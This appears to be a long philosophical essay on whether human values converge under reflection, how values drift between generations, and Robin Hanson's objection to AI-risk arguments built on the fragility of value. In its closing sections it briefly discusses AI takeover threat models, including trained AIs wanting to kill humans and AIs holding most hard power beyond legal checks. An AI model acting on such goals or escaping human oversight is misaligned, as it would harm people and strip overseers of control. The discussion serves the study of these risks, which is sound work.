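### One disagreement taken through the procedure

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) mentions two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Suppose Anna opposes it because she expects relatives and hospitals to push frail patients into it, while Ben supports it because he expects safeguards to prevent that. Both want dying people to suffer as little as possible, and neither wants anyone to die unwillingly.

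The AI finds out how such laws work in practice. If the safeguards hold, a better-informed Anna would support the law, and if they fail, a better-informed Ben would oppose it. Whoever was wrong would change their mind on seeing the evidence, as Fred would accept box B. So the distance is short, there is little spread or muddle, and their wishes cohere.

Now suppose they agree about every consequence. Anna thinks people have no right to end their own lives, and Ben thinks the decision is theirs alone. More knowledge changes neither view. More thought moves both a little, because Anna notices that she lets patients refuse treatment that would save them, and Ben notices that he would restrain a healthy teenager in a passing crisis. Anna's wish to be a better person gives her reasons both to change her view and to keep it, because she admires compassion and steadfastness. Which she puts first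 may depend on whom she meets. Growing up together might lead one to persuade the other, or might make both more set in their views. Suppose that in the end Ben still supports the law and Anna has a 70% chance of opposing it.

The AI can act on what Anna and Ben agree about, such as treating pain and protecting patients from pressure. Better medicine might end the practical dispute by curing the diseases, but the difference in values would remain. In a world where nobody has to die, Anna would want everyone to keep living, while Ben would want anyone who has had enough of life to be able to die. Each could find the other's ideal future seriously wrong.

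### Why reflection might bring people together

Much moral disagreement may rest on factual mistakes, as in Anna and Ben's first dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, and add that some may rest on errors of reasoning that people would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. They expect advanced AI to clear up many mistakes of both kinds. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy may progress slowly because human brains are so unsuited to it that even our greatest philosophers can barely do it.

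But correcting everyone's mistakes would still leave people with different starting points and different ideas about how to reflect. Nobody seems to have measured how much moral disagreement would remain if everyone had the facts right.

Yudkowsky offers a less obvious reason to hope for convergence. When people's wishes are combined, he argues, those of groups who hate each other cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while those of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. If hatred shrinks on reflection and goodwill grows, the combined wishes should become more coherent. This gives some reason to expect agreement that people should fare well, but two people full of goodwill might still disagree about what faring well is and want quite different lives for everyone.

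Yudkowsky also worries that most people may lack goodwill. Perhaps only 20% would be kind on reflection. The other 80% would look after themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. He thinks most people probably do have some wish to be better, but calls his own evidence for this worthless.

Humans also share motives and brain structure, so they start reflecting from similar places and with similar faculties. Yudkowsky points out that someone who expects other people's wishes to lead somewhere disgusting is using a human capacity for disgust, which those other people presumably have too. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this is enough for agreement on an ideal future. They compare expecting such agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The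 comparison seems fair if people must agree on one precise pattern to copy everywhere, but too strict if they only have to find each other's futures good.

If there is a moral truth, people's values could converge on it wherever they started. Sceptics use disagreement as evidence that there is no such truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes an ancient version from Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people call the same thing good and bad. In the National Humanities Center talk *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), the speaker finds arguments from widespread, intractable disagreement in Nietzsche, Charles Stevenson and John Mackie. A believer in moral truth can answer that people have so far argued with limited knowledge and short lives. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that present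 disputes are weak evidence about whether ideal reasoners would agree.

Even if everyone discovered the moral truth, they might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the moral truth to seem strange to most people, perhaps alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who like their present way of life have a reason not to investigate what morality requires. If instead people can believe an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, they may learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

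A moral truth that persuaded every reasoner would also prove more than a defender of strangers' values needs. A paperclip maximizer could discover it too, and if the discovery changed what it wanted, the fragility thesis would fail for machines as well. For the thesis to hold for machines but not for people, reflection must make the values of minds that start out close together converge without doing the same for all minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this among the possibilities. It would require the similarities among people, rather than a universal truth, to produce the convergence.

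### Why it might drive them apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close to each other. If they walk 100 miles, even a one-degree difference in direction will leave them about 1.7 miles apart. This analogy suggests that people agree as much as they do today partly because they have hardly begun to reflect.

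The comparison with walkers assumes flat ground. If they are in a valley and tend to go downhill, a longer walk may bring them closer together. Suppose two people's views move independently and at random along a line, in steps with a standard deviation of one unit. After 10,000 steps, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 141 units. If each step also removes a tenth of each person's distance from a common point, that standard deviation levels off at about 3.2 units. The comparison illustrates how reflection could separate people, but it is not evidence about whether human values have such a common point.

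The Forethought essay also gives reasons to think that present agreement is a poor guide to the slope. Much of that agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and it may end once everyone has as much of them as they can use. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with eliminating easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty. Further down, the lists diverge, and pursuing one person's best future may rule out the other's.

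Some agreement also comes from the need to get along. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Great power would free people from such pressure, just as it might free the survey respondents who rate helpfulness highly. But Mormons' disapproval of polygamy today appears to be sincere.

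Even people who start with the same theory have many choices left after reflection. Classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, like the factions that want different kinds of hedonium. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why such utilitarians should agree if there is no moral truth to guide them. Non-utilitarians have further choices, such as the rate at which to trade one good against another and how quickly each good's value diminishes. But the earlier models suggest that small differences in these rates usually do little harm.

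Extrapolating people's values further may also make them differ more. A commenter on the post *CEV* argues that the clause about the people we wish we were brings in our most abstract ideals, on which people differ most, and that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate. The commenter would first find out what humanity can agree on, then extrapolate that. This would better protect the agreement people already have, but it could also preserve their shared mistakes.

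People may not want to act on the values they would reach through reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask you to imagine buying a birthday present for your partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical thought, you would see no reason to favour your partner over anyone else. Many people would buy the present anyway. With superintelligent advisers, people might behave like politicians, who mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Wealth doesn't reliably make people act on impartial values either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without reducing them, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount. So even if everyone's idealized values were identical, the stranger in charge might pursue something else.

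### No agreed way to idealize a person

All of this assumes that each person has one set of values on reflection, which Carlsmith doubts. A simple paperclip maximizer might have its goal stored in one part of its program, so we could make it smarter without changing the goal. But human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, and idealization is supposed to turn this mixture into something coherent. We therefore can't check idealization by asking whether it preserved our true values, because those are whatever it produces.

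The most natural way to idealize a person's values is to give her all the relevant information. Full-information theories define a person's good this way. In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed person may be impossible. Knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, and some lives depend on not knowing others. Someone who has tried every way of life can't experience an Amish upbringing as a person who has known nothing else does. She could live the lives one at a time, with her memory erased in between, but she would have to remember them all to compare them. She would also need some particular temperament to make the comparison, and a timid person might rank the same lives differently from a bold one.

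A defender can reply that we don't need a perfect judge. Someone who has had two careers usually knows more about which suits her than someone who has had one, and several such improvements in judgment may be enough. These improvements would give us better advice, but making them in different ways could still lead to different values.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galactic Carlsmith's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light moving between tiny mirrors, and he says the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Present-day Carlsmith would rather create a field of happy puppies. The galactic Carlsmith calls that a terrible mistake, but present-day Carlsmith can't tell whether his galactic self has seen something precious or has become, relative to his present self, another paperclip maximizer.

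Ordinary cases raise the same problem. A novel might contain no false statements and still turn most of its readers into egoists. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss might come to think bliss is the highest good, and those who haven't tried it may attribute to addiction what users consider an insight. Anyone who hopes reflection will settle the dispute about experience machines therefore has to decide whether reflection includes trying one.

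Carlsmith considers letting people's own attitudes decide which idealization procedure to use. But their present attitudes may conflict, and may be mistaken. Asking what they would choose after idealization is circular, and a procedure can easily lead people to approve of it. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith's most hopeful answer is that many procedures for idealizing his values may lead to similar results, or at least to results that partly overlap. For example, few plausible versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. A commenter on his essay suggests taking small steps, with each slightly improved self choosing how to take the next. This might avoid obvious disasters, although small steps can also add up to a large change. Carlsmith would treat his possible selves as advisers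 and accept that some choices create his values instead of discovering them.

If he is right, each of us has a range of reflective values, so we can't just ask whether mine match a stranger's. Suppose my range is wide and the stranger's mostly overlaps it. The future she would choose might then be no worse by my standards than one I could have come to want myself. That makes it harder to object to her in particular, but it is little reassurance if many of the futures in the shared range are worthless to me now.

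### Coherent people who want terrible things

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who make no mistake by their own standards but still want something that seems crazy or monstrous. One standard example is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. Another, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday.

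*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that the preferences of the man in the Tuesday case might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets his choice. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure the Tuesday self suffers. It is doubtful whether such a man is coherent. Caligula's case doesn't raise this doubt, because he can enjoy cruelty every day.

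Street thinks a person's reasons depend on the values he happens to start with. If so, a consistent Caligula has no reason to stop. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues instead that some moral requirements hold from the point of view of any agent who acts for reasons. If she is right, no one could hold Caligula's values and be fully coherent. The same requirements would bind a sufficiently reflective machine, unless it lacked whatever makes someone an agent in her sense.

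Street's examples are weak evidence against the claim that human values converge, because someone can accept that her imaginary eccentrics are possible and deny that many real people resemble them. But if she is right, consistency alone won't make people's values converge. Any convergence must come from what people already have in common, and someone who lacks sympathy to begin with may still lack it after their values are idealized.

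### Whose values go into the procedure

If reflection preserves some differences, the result depends on who takes part. CEV starts from everyone now alive. Yudkowsky doesn't want programmers to favour their own views, and he tests this by imagining a team from al-Qaeda who are careful, intelligent and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to extrapolate his values and include the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice.

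This is a good argument for fairness among people who doubt their own judgment and don't want to fight over who goes first. It has less force for someone who already knows what she wants and could get it without help. The result also might not be good by everyone's standards. Yudkowsky accepts that a majority might do things he finds abhorrent, and suggests a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not change the plan.

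Including everyone also raises the question of what counts as a person's own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so extrapolating the baby's mind alone might produce what Yudkowsky calls a super-infant. He would let the combined wishes of humanity decide how to treat infants and whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. People not yet born count only through living people's concern for them.

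Yudkowsky later proposed testing a plan by asking whether it would have turned out well even if Archimedes had carried it out in ancient Syracuse, because on a scale of a billion years we may not be much wiser than he was. One commenter apparently took this to mean that a method for finding out what people want is bad if it gives very different results for Archimedes and for us. But a method could pass that test by ignoring people's values and always giving the same answer, and a faithful method could fail it because the Greeks really would have wanted something else.

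Some Greek values would probably have changed with better information. Aristotle defended slavery partly with the false claim that some people are by nature unable to direct their own lives. But a Greek who valued glory and mastery over others for their own sake need not have made any factual mistake, and reflection might have refined those values without removing them. The result would also depend on whom the procedure included. Slaves would presumably have opposed slavery strongly, and in Yudkowsky's original scheme a minority that feels strongly can block what a less determined majority wants.

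In the walking model, if a Greek starts 100 units from us and we all move towards the same point, less than a hundredth of a unit of the original gap remains after 100 steps. Without a common point, the whole gap remains on average, plus random drift. If there are two valleys, whether we converge depends on which side of the ridge each of us starts on. We can't run the procedure on Archimedes, so we don't know which case applies.

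### How close reflection would have to bring us

In the earlier models with diminishing returns, a stranger's ideal future could be very good by our standards even if reflection left some differences between people, as long as everyone valued the same goods and weighted them only moderately differently.

Idealizing people's values could also make matters worse. Most people today care about many things that don't fit together neatly, which protects others because every good keeps some weight. Making values consistent can mean discarding some of them. A person who now cares about pleasure, friendship and truth might decide after a thousand years that only pleasure was ever good in itself, and another might decide the same about truth. We could have trusted either of them with the future at the start, but by the end each would be one of the minds Yudkowsky describes, with a value missing.

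Appealing to idealized values can exempt other people from the fragility thesis only if reflection brings their values close enough to ours and leaves out nothing the rest of us need. Whether reflection does this is an empirical question about human minds. The evidence so far comes from people who reflected for a few decades at most, with ordinary brains, while living among neighbours they couldn't ignore.

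## How values change from one generation to the next

Values also change without anyone reflecting on them. Children grow up with different schools, machines and neighbours than their parents did, and they come to want somewhat different things. Only some of these changes should worry a person who fears that her descendants will ruin the future, and it is hard for an outside observer to tell which ones.

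### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a woman in 1900 looks after her aged parents at home, and a century later her great-granddaughter's parents live in a nursing home. Both women may want the same thing, for their parents to be safe and well, and nurses may be better at that than the great-granddaughter is. In that case she has found a new means to the same end. Or perhaps the great-grandmother believed that neglected parents come back as spirits to harm the family. If that belief is false and her great-granddaughter no longer holds it, the change corrects a factual error.

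The older woman may instead have thought that a daughter owes her parents her whole adult life. Suppose she would give up this view if she thought about it for long enough, because she never expected as much from her brothers. Her great-granddaughter's greater freedom is then an endorsed change, which people often call moral growth. Finally, the great-granddaughter may not care what happens to her parents. If the older woman would reject this attitude however much she learned and thought, the change is value drift. Only value drift gives her a reason to wish that her great-granddaughter had kept her values.

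Even someone who lives through a change may struggle to say what kind of change it was. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) separates experiences that teach a person something new from "personally transformative" ones, which change her utility function and need not teach her anything. Having a child probably both teaches a person something new and changes her utility function.

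### Some hard cases

The end of slavery fits several of these descriptions. Some defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs, as Aristotle did, others wanted power over other people, and many already accepted standards of fairness that condemned it. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, so abolition doesn't show that their rulers had changed their minds. The earlier generation also included the slaves, and abolition didn't require their values to change, only that other people start taking those values into account.

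The loss of ancestor worship looks more like drift. People who leave food for dead grandparents may do so because they believe the dead need it. If that belief is false, descendants who stop have corrected an error. But people can also value honouring the dead for its own sake. Descendants who don't know their great-grandparents' names have lost that value, and no discovery about the afterlife would have made the ancestors content with the loss.

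Families are smaller partly because parents can now meet the same goals with fewer children. Parents once needed many children because some would die and the rest would support them in old age, but medicine and pensions have made this less necessary. A couple who valued having many descendants in itself would still see smaller families as a loss, and so might a total utilitarian today. Forethought estimates that if American fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, as it did in the late 19th century, the United States would now have over a billion people.

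Contraception and medicine have removed some of the practical reasons for strict sexual norms, but Brian Tomasik suggests in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that medieval European peasants might still be horrified by modern promiscuity and irreligion. If they objected because God forbids such behaviour, they and we disagree about a fact, and which of us is wrong depends on whether there is a God who forbids it.

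Whether a change in values counts as drift also depends on what "on reflection" means. If it means learning the facts and reasoning carefully while keeping one's temperament and upbringing, a peasant who valued chastity for its own sake would probably still reject our norms, and much of what we call moral growth would count as drift. If reflection instead includes growing up among us, the peasant would accept nearly all of them, but only because he would have become one of us. Value drift would then hardly exist, since anyone raised to be indifferent to their parents would approve of that indifference.

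A useful standard has to lie in between. It could count arguments that the older generation could follow and test, but not an upbringing that would produce agreement with anything. This still leaves borderline cases. Many people have accepted homosexuality after getting to know gay neighbours, and it isn't obvious whether they learned a fact or gained a new sympathy.

### Whether adults change their minds

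Opinion in a country shifts either because people change their minds or because new people replace them. Someone who changes her mind has at least had a chance to compare the two views, but replacement can shift opinion without anyone in the older generation accepting the new view.

A population's values can change substantially as younger generations replace older ones, even if no one changes their mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, note that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later the opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Suppose that in 1972 the law was supported by 60% of the older half of adults and 20% of the younger half. Thirty years later, the older half has died and a new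 generation has replaced them. If the younger half have kept their views and nobody in the new generation supports the law, overall support has fallen from 40% to 10%.

In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) measured how much of the change in each opinion was due to period effects, which move people of all ages at the same time, and how much was due to cohort effects, which come from differences between people born at different times. Kiley and Vaisey summarize the results as evidence that cultural change most likely happens as younger cohorts replace older ones.

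Kiley and Vaisey then tested individuals directly, using panels in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. If someone changes her mind between the first and second interviews and the change lasts, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she only wavers around a settled view, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of 183 items, or about 40%.

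One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of them were wavering, about 129 should have repeated the new answer the third time, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people as evidence of lasting change, which is under 1% of the sample. (This is probably too low, because half of those who really changed would have been among the 129 anyway. About 37 real changers would explain the figures, which is still under 2%.)

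When lasting change varied consistently with age, it was usually more common among younger people. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. Older respondents changed more on some other questions, including whether aging parents should live with their children, perhaps because many people form a firm view about this only when their own parents grow old.

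However, the method ignores any shift that moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, so it could miss a whole country becoming more tolerant. Four years is also a short time to observe change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical model to over 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people settled into before adulthood. But their data came from three-wave panels of the same survey.

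Longer studies show more lasting change among adults. Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* and found strong support for the claim that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Cohort replacement also seems to matter outside politics. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and attributed slightly more than half of the variation over time to cohort succession.

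Much of the change in values between generations comes from people who never held the older view. Such a change isn't necessarily value drift, because the older generation might have accepted it with more facts and time. But we usually can't point to their actual agreement as evidence that they would have.

### Countries moving apart

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and autonomy. His colleague Christian Welzel calls the newer values "emancipative" and thinks wealth and security encourage them. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes Inglehart and Welzel's map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and homeland, to secular ones, and the other from survival to self-expression. If development moves every society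 in the same direction, we can partly predict what our descendants will value, and rich countries should become more alike.

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They calculated each country's average for 40 values and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread increased for 27 of the values, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Countries moved apart fastest on questions that set individual freedom against obedience, mostly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

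When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In the survey's latest results, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Wealth alone doesn't explain such gaps. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

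Hong Kong may be following Canada with a delay, in which case the gap will eventually close. Differences between countries can grow for decades even if all of them are moving in the same direction, because some move faster. The divergence has also slowed. In the 33 countries with data for three successive decades, values were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. But a delay can't easily explain Australia and Pakistan, which moved in opposite directions. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, so region and religion seem to influence how development changes values.

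These are mostly changes in how much weight people give to values their grandparents also recognized. An Australian parent who no longer stresses obedience still has sympathy and a taste for novelty. In the earlier models with diminishing returns, moderate changes in weight did little harm, but those models don't cover many such changes in a row.

### What drives the changes

Persuasion is the most likely source of endorsed change, because a good argument appeals to something the listener already accepts. Groups that suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by arguing, striking and protesting. But the panel studies suggest that persuasion works slowly on adults. Force has often changed values that argument had not. Germany and Japan, for instance, embraced democratic values after they lost the Second World War.

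New technology can change values without any argument. Farming made settled, unequal societies possible, and the values that suited them, such as greater acceptance of inequality and slavery, seem mostly to have followed. Over very long periods, technology probably matters more than anything else. The average society of AD 1000 would surely have been much more like that of 10,000 BC if nobody had learned to farm or work metal.

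Chance can affect values for centuries. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won World War II.

Competition can change a population's values even if no individual's values change. Suppose couples in one community have three children each, couples in another have two, and all the children keep their parents' values. If the communities start out equal in size, the first will outnumber the second by 58 to 1 after ten generations. Parents who could choose their children's genes might pass on their values more reliably, but the families with the most children would still gain influence. Parents might also choose genes for other traits, such as a stronger work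 ethic, and thereby change values much faster than before. Until now, the close genetic similarity between generations has limited such changes.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Competition can keep people in a way of life they dislike, or it can change what they want. The second effect would last even if competition later stopped, because the people then free to choose would already have different values.

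Assadi describes three conditions that might let humanity escape. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, separate groups might still coordinate, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they limited licences and took turns at the best spots. If defence is much easier than attack, groups don't need to coordinate, because each can ignore its rivals. The people of the Andaman Islands, for example, could keep foraging as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

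If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept a chance of at least 21%. Assadi lowers the result to allow for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. The assumption of inevitability is open to doubt, since many practices survive today despite being a competitive disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He thinks such practices can survive because technology now changes too quickly for selection to favour one set of institutions for long, and because most people have more than they need to survive, but both conditions may be temporary.

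An evolutionary future could still be good, and Assadi leaves that question open. Most of us are glad to live in the world that farming eventually produced, but that isn't strong evidence that our foraging ancestors would have been glad to live in it.

### Why the past looks like progress

Our values are a product of history, so we would probably approve of history's direction wherever it had led. This weakens a common reason for trusting later generations, which is that morality seems to have improved so much already. Most of us, for example, think today's views on slavery, democracy and women are far better than those of 300 years ago.

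Suppose a society's values move along a line, one unit per generation in a random direction. Typically, they were about 32 units from their present position a thousand generations ago, 10 units away a hundred generations ago, and 3 units away ten generations ago. A historian who judged the past by her own values would see gradual progress towards the truth, and so would a historian in any other century, with different values. We should expect a trend towards our own values whether morality has improved or changed at random, so the trend by itself is not evidence of improvement.

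Other evidence doesn't have this flaw. Someone can defend abolition by pointing to the false beliefs behind slavery and to standards that slaveholders already applied to one another, without relying on the fact that most people now agree with her. The same kind of evidence separates endorsed change from drift, and it is much stronger for abolition than for the loss of ancestor worship. So the bias undermines general confidence in progress but does little to weaken the case for particular improvements.

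By many people's standards, the record is also mixed. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and according to Forethought, it now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Changes for the worse are easy to overlook, partly because the people who point them out often defend views that have become taboo.

Even real progress might not continue. Tomasik imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, that notices tails getting longer and concludes that the trend will never end. He thinks the recent growth of compassion could be just as temporary. The comparison is a little unfair because we, unlike the mammal, know some of the reasons for the change we see. But those reasons may not apply to the moral problems that remain. Forethought observes that oppressed people could protest and organize, but chickens and people who don't yet exist can't.

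### Deciding now or leaving it to successors

Sometimes a generation can choose whether to trust its successors with a decision. Suppose the decision is what share of a valley to flood for a reservoir, and nobody can reverse it. The best share depends partly on facts, such as how much water people will need, and partly on how much they care about the valley. Later generations will know more of the facts, but they may want something different.

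A simple economic model measures each generation's loss by the square of the distance between the share chosen and the share it would choose if it knew everything. Its expected loss is then

v + g²,

where v is the variance of the decision-maker's error about the facts and g is the gap between the two generations' preferences. Waiting is worthwhile if v falls by more than g².

Let v be 100 if the first generation decides, 60 if the second does, and 30 if the third does. Each generation wants to flood 5 percentage points more than the one before. The table shows the expected losses.

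| Who decides | Loss to the first generation | Loss to the second | Loss to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| Second generation | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| Third generation | 130 | 55 | 30 |

The first generation would like the second to decide. But the second would rather leave the decision to the third, because that lowers its own loss from 60 to 55. The third generation then decides, provided that its successors would know only a little more. The first generation foresees this and decides immediately, because it then loses 100 instead of 130. The three generations together lose 425, compared with 230 if the second had decided and 215 if the third had.

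A binding agreement would help. If the second generation made the decision, it would lose 5 and the first would gain 15, so the first could compensate the second and still be better off. But the dead can't easily enforce an agreement with their heirs.

In the model, every change in preferences counts against waiting, even one the first generation would accept on reflection. Suppose the first generation would accept 4 of the 5 points of change in each generation, and only 1 is value drift. Its losses are then 100 if it decides, 61 if the second generation does and 34 if the third does, so it should be happy to wait. People who agree about how much their grandchildren will know and what they will want can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because some would accept a change that others consider value drift.

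Trusting successors with every decision requires nearly perfect agreement on values, but trusting them with particular kinds of problem can make sense even when values differ moderately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches this conclusion about people who delegate to AI systems, and the reasoning carries over to heirs. A generation therefore has most reason to make an irreversible decision itself when its successors are unlikely to learn much that is relevant and are likely to want something it would never accept.

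## Robin Hanson's objection from the drift of descendants' values

Robin Hanson thinks most people would want to stop their descendants' values from changing at all if they could see where change leads, and he thinks they would be wrong to want this. He also argues from the history of values that our descendants will probably become very unlike us even if nobody builds an intelligent machine. Anyone who follows the standard argument and condemns machines for being different should therefore condemn our descendants too. The LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* reproduces an early version of this argument, his reply to an article on AI risk in a 2013 anthology.

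### The premises

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) gives the most compact version of the objection. Hanson wrote it on the day Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he finds two arguments. The first is that a mind's evolution or training tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. No one would have predicted from natural selection that humans would like sucralose or that peacocks would like enormous tails. By the same argument, we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they could want would involve killing us. The second argument, which is closely related to the fragility thesis, is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare, so training is unlikely to produce them.

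Hanson replies that these arguments "prove way too much". His reasoning has three premises, though he leaves the third unstated:

1. Human values have changed greatly and will go on changing, with or without AI.
2. The two arguments apply to any minds that selection or training has changed, including our descendants.
3. Our ordinary descendants' lives will not be worthless.

If all three are true, something is wrong with the arguments about machines. To show this, Hanson divides future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be stronger, so by the book's reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. But neither group will be happy by then, so he asks why anyone should care.

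He had defended the first premise in 2023, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. There he assumes that culture can make people very different from one another, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Some of us might then live among descendants who are more powerful than we are and don't share our values.

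Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show which of the book's arguments is wrong. The fragility thesis is a claim about what happens if a value goes missing, while the argument about training is a reason to expect that some will. Someone can keep the thesis and reject the second premise by saying that human families pass on the important values much more reliably than AI companies do.

### Three claims that Hanson doubts

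Hanson lists three strong claims in the case against AI that he thinks we can reasonably doubt:

1. Joy and happiness are very rare.
2. Past selection or training allows no predictions at all about what a mind will want.
3. All influence on a new kind of mind has to come early, and afterwards there is none.

Hanson's only reply to the possibility of a future without conscious enjoyment is that joy seems likely to be common. If he is right, that future is less likely. But a universe can be full of joy and still fail Yudkowsky's test, because Yudkowsky's imagined mind without boredom enjoys its single best moment forever.

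The second claim is stronger than the one Hanson attributes to the book in his own summary, which is that we can learn "little" from training rather than nothing. Readers of a copy of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much we can learn. Falk Lieder argued that our taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals crude detectors for useful things like calories, and new things that resemble them set off the same detectors. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for ice cream but hardly for poetry, chess or monasticism. Another reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry on dogs, which are mostly friendly because breeders refuse to breed from the aggressive ones. Dogs show that selection can produce a desired character, but breeders have never had to do this with animals more powerful than themselves.

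The third claim matters most here. Hanson expects a long period in which people watch how machines behave and reward what they like, much as Grace expected society to correct its misaligned members. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that law and social pressure will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

All three claims seem false of children. Parents can see that their children feel joy, can predict a fair amount about what they will want, and go on influencing them for decades. If the claims are true of machines and false of children, the book's argument doesn't extend to our descendants, at least not to the next few generations. Hanson's objection therefore depends on machines and descendants being alike in these respects. His objection is stronger for distant descendants, since our influence on them ends when we and everyone we taught have died.

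### Whether core values have changed

Hanson discussed his argument in recorded conversations with Katja Grace, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The game designer Frank Lantz condensed and paraphrased all three in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, and warned readers not to treat the paraphrases as quotations.

Grace disputes the first premise. She grants that instrumental values change a lot, but suspects that the core values underneath them, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. For instance, she likes broccoli and wouldn't mind if her tastes changed, but she would mind losing the wish to eat food she enjoys.

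Hanson answers that attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have changed, and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that anyone can identify the core. People may want profits in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make profits, and they mostly don't know which. Grace accepts this, but says she can still recognize a loss. A world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows is missing whatever she cares about, even if she can't say exactly what that is.

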